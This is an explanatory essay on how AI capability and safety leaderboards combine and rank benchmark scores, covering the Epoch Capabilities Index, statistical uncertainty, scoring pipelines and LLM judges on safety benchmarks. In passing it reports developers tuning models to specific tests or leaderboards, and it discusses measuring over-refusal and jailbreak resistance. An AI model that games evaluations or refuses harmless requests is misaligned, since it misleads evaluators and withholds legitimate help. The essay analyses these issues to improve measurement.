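The obvious way to deal with gaps is to average whatever scores a model has. Three imaginary models show what goes wrong:

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 73 | 27 | 65 |
| Q | 88 | 50 | – | 69 |
| R | 82 | – | – | 82 |

Model P beats model Q on both tests they share, and Q beats model R on the only test they share. Their averages put the three models in the opposite order, because Q has no score on the hard test and R has a score only on the easy one. A developer could rise in the ranking by not publishing results on hard tests.

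Counting missing scores as zero gives the right order here (65, 46 and 27). But a strong new model that had taken only the hard test and solved half of it would average 17 and come last. Leaderboard makers could also compare models only on tests that all of them took. In the example, that leaves only the easy test, which barely separates P from Q. Over several years, there may be no test that every model took.

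### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as they estimate how capable each model is. They use the item response theory formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve is steepest at 50%, where C equals D, and flattens out near 0% and 100%, where the benchmark is too hard or too easy to show much difference between models.

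Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. For a model with a capability of 150, the predicted score on ARC-AGI is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
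| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to 145, while WeirdML gives some information about a much wider range of models.

The scores of P, Q and R come from the same formula, with slopes of 0.1 and difficulties of 120, 140 and 160. Anyone who knows the slopes and difficulties can work backwards from a single score:

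C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

R's 82% on the easy test gives a capability of about 120 + 15 = 135. P's 27% on the hard test gives about 160 − 10 = 150, and its other two scores give the same estimate. R therefore ranks last and P first, even though they took different numbers of tests.

In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program has to find them along with the capabilities:

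1. Ho and colleagues took scores from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and from outside sources, which often don't. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. The program sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
3. It predicts all 1,324 scores and adds up the squared errors, plus a small penalty for large values.
4. It adjusts the numbers until the total stops falling, which usually takes a few seconds.

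The method estimates 255 numbers: a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. It depends on models that were evaluated on several of the same benchmarks, because their scores show which benchmarks are harder. If early models had been evaluated only on old benchmarks and recent models only on new ones, the program could move all the capabilities and difficulties in one group up or down together without changing any prediction.

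The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Google DeepMind funded the original research, and some of its staff co-authored it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Why the scale needs two fixed points

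Like any item response theory scale, this one has no natural zero or unit, so its makers have to choose both. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction the same. In the ARC-AGI example, doing this gives 0.42 × (75 − 72.7), which is still 0.97.

Ho and colleagues fixed both with one benchmark, by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses two models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Readers are more likely to have used these models than to have an idea of how hard WinoGrande is. If s and g are the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the original scale, a model with an estimate of C gets

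index score = 130 + 20 × (C − s) / (g − s)

The choice of anchor models has little effect on scores between the anchors but can have a large effect on scores outside them. Ho and colleagues list two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with capabilities of 1.81 and 1.97. OpenAI's o3, which is between the anchors at 2.51, would score 146.7 with the first version as the lower anchor and 145.9 with the second. GPT-4, which is below both anchors, would score 125 with the first version and 119 with the second.

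The strongest models now score far above the upper anchor. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 2.2 times the distance between the anchors. If better data raised the estimate for GPT-5 by the equivalent of one point and changed nothing else, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to about 172, since GPT-5 has to stay at 150. Epoch AI gives the two anchor models no margin of error because their scores are fixed, so any uncertainty about them becomes part of the uncertainty about every other model.

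The level of performance an anchor score represents can also change while the score stays the same. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. The index now gives each model one score for all its effort settings, based on its best result on each benchmark, so 150 may represent a slightly stronger GPT-5 than it did at launch. Epoch AI has said it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive.

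### How well the scale predicts other results

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale against an external measure, the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people take to do the task. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested the line on the rest. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85.

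GPQA Diamond alone reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had results on it, and high values are easier to get with so few. The combined scale therefore did better than a typical benchmark, though not better than all of them. This test would be hard to repeat with the current index, because the index now includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks.

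Ho and colleagues also used the line to convert progress into growth in time horizons. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The slope of the line is 3.69, so time horizons grew by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around five months, while a footnote gives about four. The formula gives 4.1 months, which agrees with the footnote. A doubling time of five months corresponds to a gain of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval.

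The team then varied their own choices:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The benchmark used as the anchor | Very small changes in most estimates |
| The set of benchmarks, in 100 random selections | Median growth of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| The curve, replaced by a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% | Almost the same fit (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864) |
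| The period, extended to include data from before 2023 | Growth of 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55 |

The period mattered more than the anchor. Random selections also can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole collection, and Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Comparing score gains calls for caution too. Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to a rise from 140 to 150, but whether those steps are equal depends partly on the curve, and the data don't clearly favor either curve.

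A long scale can help detect changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Automatic detection is less reliable. When Ho and colleagues simulated data without any acceleration, their method falsely detected it 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

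### Specialized models and domain indices

A model's residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted scores, show where one number describes it badly. Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on image tasks, while Gemini models had the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability. The second, which its author called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

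Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to make such differences visible, and explains how they work in *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. For cybersecurity, it first fits a separate version of the general index with 34 more cybersecurity benchmarks, because the original contains almost none.

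The model that ranks higher on a general index can rank lower in a particular subject. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering, however, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

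Domain indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have scores of 130 and 150 in every domain, however much AI improved in that domain between the two models. If mathematics scores rise unusually fast as general capability grows, the general fit gives mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, and the mathematics index doesn't show the faster progress. It can still show a sudden jump by one model or by one developer's models.

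### Which results count

By September 2026, the index had grown from 41 benchmarks to 59 and covered 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sets out how results enter the calculation:

- Every benchmark needs a scale from 0 to 1, so the index leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo ratings.
- If guessing would earn points, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing earns 0. On a test with four options, 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%.
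- If a known share of the questions is faulty, Epoch AI raises the scores to make up for it. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its questions in Tiers 1–3, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a score of 40% becomes 70%.
- If a model has results at several effort settings, the highest score on each benchmark counts.
- The index excludes models released before 2023 because there is too little data on them.

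A model's highest score shows what it can do at its best, but using that score favors models that people have tested more often, since each run is another chance of a lucky result.

A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. The domain indices require two scores between 5% and 95% in the domain. These rules exclude models whose results give little information about where they belong on the scale. For example, scores of 97% on every benchmark would show that a model is strong, but not how strong. If developers improve models faster than researchers write hard tests, the rules could delay scores for the models that readers most want to know about.

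Related benchmarks can still give one skill extra weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions were the same. The current list has both versions of ARC-AGI and both versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Fitting results on individual questions would solve the problem, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

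### Selective reporting and very hard tests

The formula ignores why a score is missing. If a developer publishes only a model's best results, the estimate will be too high. For example, a model with a capability of 145 should score about 49% on WeirdML. If its developer trained it on similar tasks and it scored 59%, the estimate from that result alone would be 150.

Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, both of which include bad results as well as good ones. It relies on developers' own figures for only 14 of the 59 benchmarks, mostly old ones such as MMLU and WinoGrande. However, independent testing doesn't help if developers have trained their models for the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weights models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

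Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect of training for particular benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks on which a major developer had publicly reported a result with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this one may be due to chance. The test was also imprecise, because a developer can report a score without having trained for the benchmark.

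A single low score on a new, very hard benchmark isn't enough to determine its difficulty, because the estimate also depends on the benchmark's slope. When a model with a capability of 174 scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 213 if its slope is 0.1, but about 193 if its slope is 0.2. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them.

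Scores near 100% are just as hard to handle. In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the index for depending on this choice. The cutoff could matter because, under the index's formula, a predicted score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above it. A model's other scores limit the effect, but this technical choice can still affect its rank.

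### Refitting or freezing old scores

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. GPT-5 nano rose from 138.8 in an earlier table to 140.9 in a later one. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's article and 169 by November 19, 2026. New results and the new statistical method could each have contributed to these changes.

Revising old scores mostly helps researchers, since new data can correct old mistakes, but it is a problem for anyone who writes a score into a rule. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models reach 205 ECI points. If scores rise 14 points a year, a 3-point revision would move that deadline by about two and a half months without any change in the models. A rule like this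 should specify a dated version of the index and who will use it to calculate new scores.

Scores from two indexes may not be comparable even if both use the same formula. Anthropic adapted the Epoch AI index for internal use and added many private benchmarks. Few models have results on both the public and the private tests, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

Artificial Analysis freezes ratings instead of refitting them for part of its index. In AA-Briefcase, judges compare the work of two models, and the results produce Elo ratings on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1,000. Such ratings normally change as new models join the comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so later releases don't change the rating's contribution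 to the model's total.

Freezing a rating also preserves any error in it. If a model entered with a rating of 1,600 and later comparisons showed that 1,560 was more accurate, it would keep an advantage of 0.3 points on the index. That small advantage could determine which of two closely scored models ranks higher if they entered months apart. Freezing doesn't protect scores from a change of method either. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed how Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings, which shifted them but largely preserved their order.

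There is also an intermediate option, which Epoch AI uses for its domain indices. The makers can fix the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks and estimate only the capabilities of new models:

| Method | Do old scores change? | What happens to early mistakes? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit everything | Yes | New data can correct them | Research on long-term progress |
| Fix the benchmarks, estimate new models | Only if the old model has new results | Errors in difficulty remain | Rules and thresholds |
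| Freeze each model's score | No | They all remain | A stable public table |

A public leaderboard could refit its main table and keep dated copies of old versions. Anyone applying a fixed threshold could then score new models with an old copy until models saturate its benchmarks.

A leaderboard that averages scores instead of fitting them can connect two versions of its suite by running some models on both. If one model scored 50 on the old version and 30 on the new one, and another scored 60 and 44, then

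new score = 1.4 × old score − 40

A score of 55 on the old version would become 37 on the new one. Two models scored on both versions are enough to draw the line that converts old scores to new ones, but not to check it, so the benchmark's makers should use a dozen or more from different developers. If those models fall far from the line, the two versions measure different things and no formula can convert one score into the other. Open-weights models work especially well for this because the makers can keep unchanged copies.

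### Whether one scale could work for safety

The same method could also put dangerous capabilities on a long scale. Epoch AI already does this with its cybersecurity index, which can include models that have too few results for a general score.

A single scale would be much harder to justify for safe behavior than for capability, where it works fairly well because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two factors in safety benchmarks, and strictness about harmful requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness. If some models had only refusal results and others only truthfulness results, a single scale would compare the models as if both kinds of test measured the same ability.

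An over-refusal benchmark would be hard to put on the same scale as benchmarks that measure refusal of harmful requests, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If a higher score on the scale meant refusing more harmful requests, the over-refusal benchmark would need a negative slope. Epoch AI's current method allows only positive slopes, so it would probably give the benchmark a slope close to zero, which would almost remove it from the ranking. Allowing negative slopes wouldn't help, because the scale would then measure strictness, and a model would gain points for refusing harmless requests.

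Separate scales for refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness would avoid these problems, as long as enough models took several benchmarks of each kind. Jailbreak tests need further care because the formula gives each benchmark one difficulty for all models. Once developers have trained their models to resist a published set of attacks, that set will be easier for later models, even if new attacks still work on them. Developers can also change the filters around a model without changing its name. Leaderboard maintainers should therefore treat each new set of attacks as a new benchmark, and treat a model as new whenever its safeguards change. They should also run a few unchanged open-weights models on every set so that scores on different sets can be compared.

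## Measuring how certain a ranking is

Two models' scores can be measured in comparable ways and still be too close to rank. Either score could have been different if the benchmark's makers had picked other items, the model had answered differently on another run, the test had run on another computer, or another grader had read the answers. Adding items reduces the effect of chance in the choice of items and in the model's answers. It doesn't correct for a computer with too little memory or a grader who is too strict.

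### The margin of error on one score

The usual margin of error treats the items as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. For a model that gets a share p of N items right,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A model that scores 80% on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 11 points, so its score on the whole pool of tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

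A two-point lead on this benchmark is a difference of one task. If the two models had been tested on different sets of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single model's score, or 8 points, and a lead would have to reach about 16 points to be clearly more than luck. Lowering that threshold to two points would take about 3,100 tasks per model.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is for readers who want to know how a model would do on similar tasks. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Leaderboard publishers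 should state which kind of accuracy their margins describe.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. Ten paraphrases of one question are not ten independent items, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates its margins from whole questions. It cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

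### Randomness in the answers

Suppose model A always solves the same 40 of the 50 tasks, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each one. The formula gives both a standard error of 5.7 points. On a second run, A would get 80% again, but B could easily get 74% or 86%. Averaging many runs would remove most of B's error but none of A's, which comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. With K runs of each task, the formula becomes

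standard error = √((item variance + answer variance / K) / N)

Item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and answer variance measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task. For a single run, the two add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the example. If each is 0.08, running every task five times reduces the margin from 11 points to 8.6, and more runs can't reduce it below 7.8.

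Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in twelve configurations and ran each configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

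A model's answers can vary between runs even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to 0, although in theory this setting should make them repeatable. Small differences in how the computers process requests can change an early word and lead the agent to take different steps. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web development tasks switched between pass and fail in two runs of the same model at temperature 0. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five public attempts per task.

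### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models take the same test, an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the lead. Suppose one model solves 41 of 50 tasks and another solves 40. The first solves three tasks that the second fails, and the second solves two that the first fails. The standard error of the difference is then about 4.5 points, compared with 8 if the models had taken separate sets of tasks. The two-point lead is still weak evidence that the first model is better, because a fair coin could easily land heads three times out of five.

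*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how paired comparisons and repeated runs improve precision on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because randomness in the answers usually contributes more to paired differences than the choice of problems does.

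Wang also found that, with one answer per item, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. As a rule of thumb, a lead on the 50-task benchmark would therefore need to be about 11 points. But two versions of one model may fail nearly the same tasks, so a small difference between them can be reliable even if their separate intervals overlap. Wang points out that no single margin per model can be right for every comparison.

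### Software and hardware

An AI agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processing power, so its score depends partly on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced.

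Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed. Beyond that, the agent could solve tasks in ways that were previously impossible. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under a strict limit the program crashes before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

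The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Running more tasks wouldn't remove this error, because the same limits would apply to all of them.

### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard is usually somewhat too high, even if each score is unbiased. Suppose ten models would each solve 80% of all similar tasks, and each takes the 50-task benchmark. If chance affects their scores independently, the highest score will be about 88% on average. This effect is known as the winner's curse, and it occurs because the model with the highest score is likely to have been lucky.

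*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. On average, the winner scored about 1.2 points above its true score, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 10 points apart, this inflation almost disappeared because luck rarely decided the winner.

To estimate how much luck inflates the top score on a real leaderboard, researchers draw a random sample of its tasks, allowing repeats, and rank the models again. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, each sample has 268. They subtract the sample winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample, and average this difference over 5,000 samples. Luck affects scores more in smaller samples, so they multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73. The result is the number of points to subtract from the top score. The same method gives an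 adjustment for every other place.

They applied this to 14 public benchmarks. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on seven benchmarks. They also used the samples to find each model's plausible ranks, and grouped neighboring models into a tier if their 80% intervals all shared at least one rank. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier had more than one model. Six of the benchmarks show the range:

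| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
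| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first place, 0.4 points ahead of the third. After adjustment, the lead was 0.1 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment, so some of the announced records may have been due to luck.

To test the adjustment, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and then scored them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, though it can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between reruns or for leaked items. Halving the inflation in the winner's score by adding tasks takes about four times as many. Models in the same tier are ones the benchmark can't separate, and they may not be equally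 good. Tiers get larger at higher confidence levels. With 99% intervals, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models to 29.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A rank interval gives the places a model could plausibly hold. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build rank intervals by comparing every pair of models on the same items. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 8 are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 7. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so at the 5% significance level about five pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore require stronger evidence before counting a difference as significant.

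A test of the method on MMLU used 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 ways of wording the prompt, for 570,000 answers per model. Treating every answer as a separate observation shrank the intervals to a single rank. The intervals widened when the 57 subjects were treated as the sample, and three models could each be fourth from the top. The wider intervals are more useful to someone who wants to know how the models would rank on other subjects. Changing the prompts mattered less than changing the subjects.

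A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini ignored differences of less than 2 percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped even with all 570,000 answers. On virology questions alone, the models were nearly indistinguishable.

An index made from several benchmarks is also uncertain. If four 50-task benchmarks have equal weight and a model scores 80% on each, the margin of error on its average is about 5.5 points. That margin treats the four benchmarks as fixed, so it understates the uncertainty if the leaderboard's makers could just as reasonably have chosen four others.

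### When the scoring procedure changes the result

The software that turns answers into scores can matter far more than the choice of items. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, enough to keep the sampling margin below 0.6 points. Its two scoring methods gave these results:

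| Model | Answer read from the model's text | Option to which the model gives the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points under one method and trails by 27 under the other. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. For a buyer whose staff will read the model's written answers, scoring the text is closer to actual use, provided the scoring software can find the answer in it.

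Some of the other problems were mistakes. One benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma-4, which gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, scored 100% instead of 0.2%. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With the higher limit, it scored 81.4%.

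When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. These moves nearly always went in the same direction when the team resampled the questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain them. Other consistent settings might produce a different order, so the new ranking isn't necessarily correct.

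The usual margin of error also doesn't account for faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Such faults can lower the highest possible score, as with the first version of FrontierMath.

### Judges in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are especially sensitive to scoring because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. Many use a language model as a judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests under twelve sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording the instructions without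 changing their structure could move it by 20 percentage points.

The rankings changed less than the scores. Zhang compared them using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.89, so two sets of instructions typically disagreed about fewer than one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with every set of instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, tied once with GPT-4.1. In the middle, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places. The order of the two safest models was also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 often swapped places when Zhang resampled the requests.

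Much of the disagreement came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Copyright requests are already worth leaving out of a refusal score because they depend on memorization, and leaving them out would also make the score more stable. Zhang had no human ratings to show which instructions were most accurate.

Leaderboard makers also have to decide how to treat answers that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe. Suppose one model refuses half of all harmful requests and complies with the rest, while another answers everything with gibberish. If ambiguous answers count as half safe, both models score 50%. The second model scores 0% if they count as harmful and 100% if they count as safe. If the makers drop ambiguous answers, the second model has no score.

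Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried these options on 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In a comparison of 16 of them, the judge labelled 55% of HarmBench answers ambiguous, and a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places across the options. On Simple Safety Tests, whose requests are short and obviously unsafe, only 6% of answers were ambiguous and ranks varied by an average of 0.75 places. Ambiguous answers were often incoherent or off topic, and larger models gave fewer of them. Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the ambiguity rate. They also suggest multiplying the score by the share of unambiguous answers, but this would give the gibberish model 0%, the same score as a model that complied with every harmful request.

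*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored the answers to five safety benchmarks' requests with each of the five benchmarks' scoring methods. Across 13 open models, the median standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 when the requests changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because scoring mattered more for only eight of the 13 models. One method labeled 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's requests unsafe, while another labeled 12% of the same answers unsafe.

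Here too, the models at the top and bottom moved least. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination compared, and two models altered to stop refusing stayed among the four least safe. A finance model in the middle moved across nine places. Clear differences between models survive a change of judge, but small ones often don't, so the top of a ranking is secure only if the leader is well ahead. The leader on SWE-bench Verified was not. Agreement between the safety benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. They ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but not on privacy, where it was 0.29.

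### What to print beside each score

A leaderboard could show most of this information in a few extra columns. For an imaginary model, they might contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Score, 95% margin, items and runs | 80% ± 11 (50 tasks, one run) |
| Rank interval | 3rd to 9th of 20 |
| Unreadable or ambiguous answers | 4%, counted as failures |
| Range under other reasonable scoring rules | 74% to 83% |
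| Test conditions | Software version, time and memory limits, date |
| Grader | Judge model, exact instructions, pass threshold |

Models that the benchmark can't separate should share a place, and the top score should appear alongside its adjustment for the winner's curse. For an index, the makers can resample the items within each benchmark, recalculate the index and rank the models again, repeating this a few thousand times. Calculating the range of results under other scoring rules takes fairly little work if they keep the models' original answers, because they only have to repeat the grading.

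Leaderboard maintainers should publish each model's result on every item so that readers can compare any two models directly. Makers of private benchmarks can do this too, by listing item numbers instead of the questions.

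## How leaderboards steer developers and researchers

A margin of error accounts for chance but not for developers preparing for the test. Developers have a reason to prepare, because a high rank can bring customers, investors and press coverage. For an academic researcher, it can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. If developers and researchers work to raise their rank, the people who choose the benchmarks also influence what gets built.

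### Evidence that effort follows rank

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for making funding decisions and became the main way to evaluate machine learning models and coordinate research. A researcher with a new method now has to show, above all, that it beats the best previous score.

Highly ranked models also tend to be commercially successful. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared ratings on Arena (formerly LMArena) with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the traffic that could be matched to Arena ratings. This doesn't show that high rank attracts customers, because good models would attract both votes and customers even if nobody read the ranking.

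Direct evidence that leaderboards change what developers build is scarcer than claims that they do. The clearest case is Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Arena. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). They then added the downloadable version.

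It is harder to tell whether leaderboards steer the whole industry. Raman and colleagues followed eight categories of Arena votes, including coding, math and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. New models improved most in the categories where their developers had trailed the best rival. Each extra 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement, and random noise in the ratings did not seem to explain this. We would expect this pattern if developers were chasing rank, but it could also arise if customers complained about weak spots or if catching up is easier than leading. Raman and colleagues say their data don't show that evaluation caused the pattern.

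Some developers' models have kept their own strengths and weaknesses despite competition. The gap between the leader and the 50th model shrank by 66% between July 2024 and September 2026, but Cohere's models, for example, consistently did better at creative writing than their overall level would suggest.

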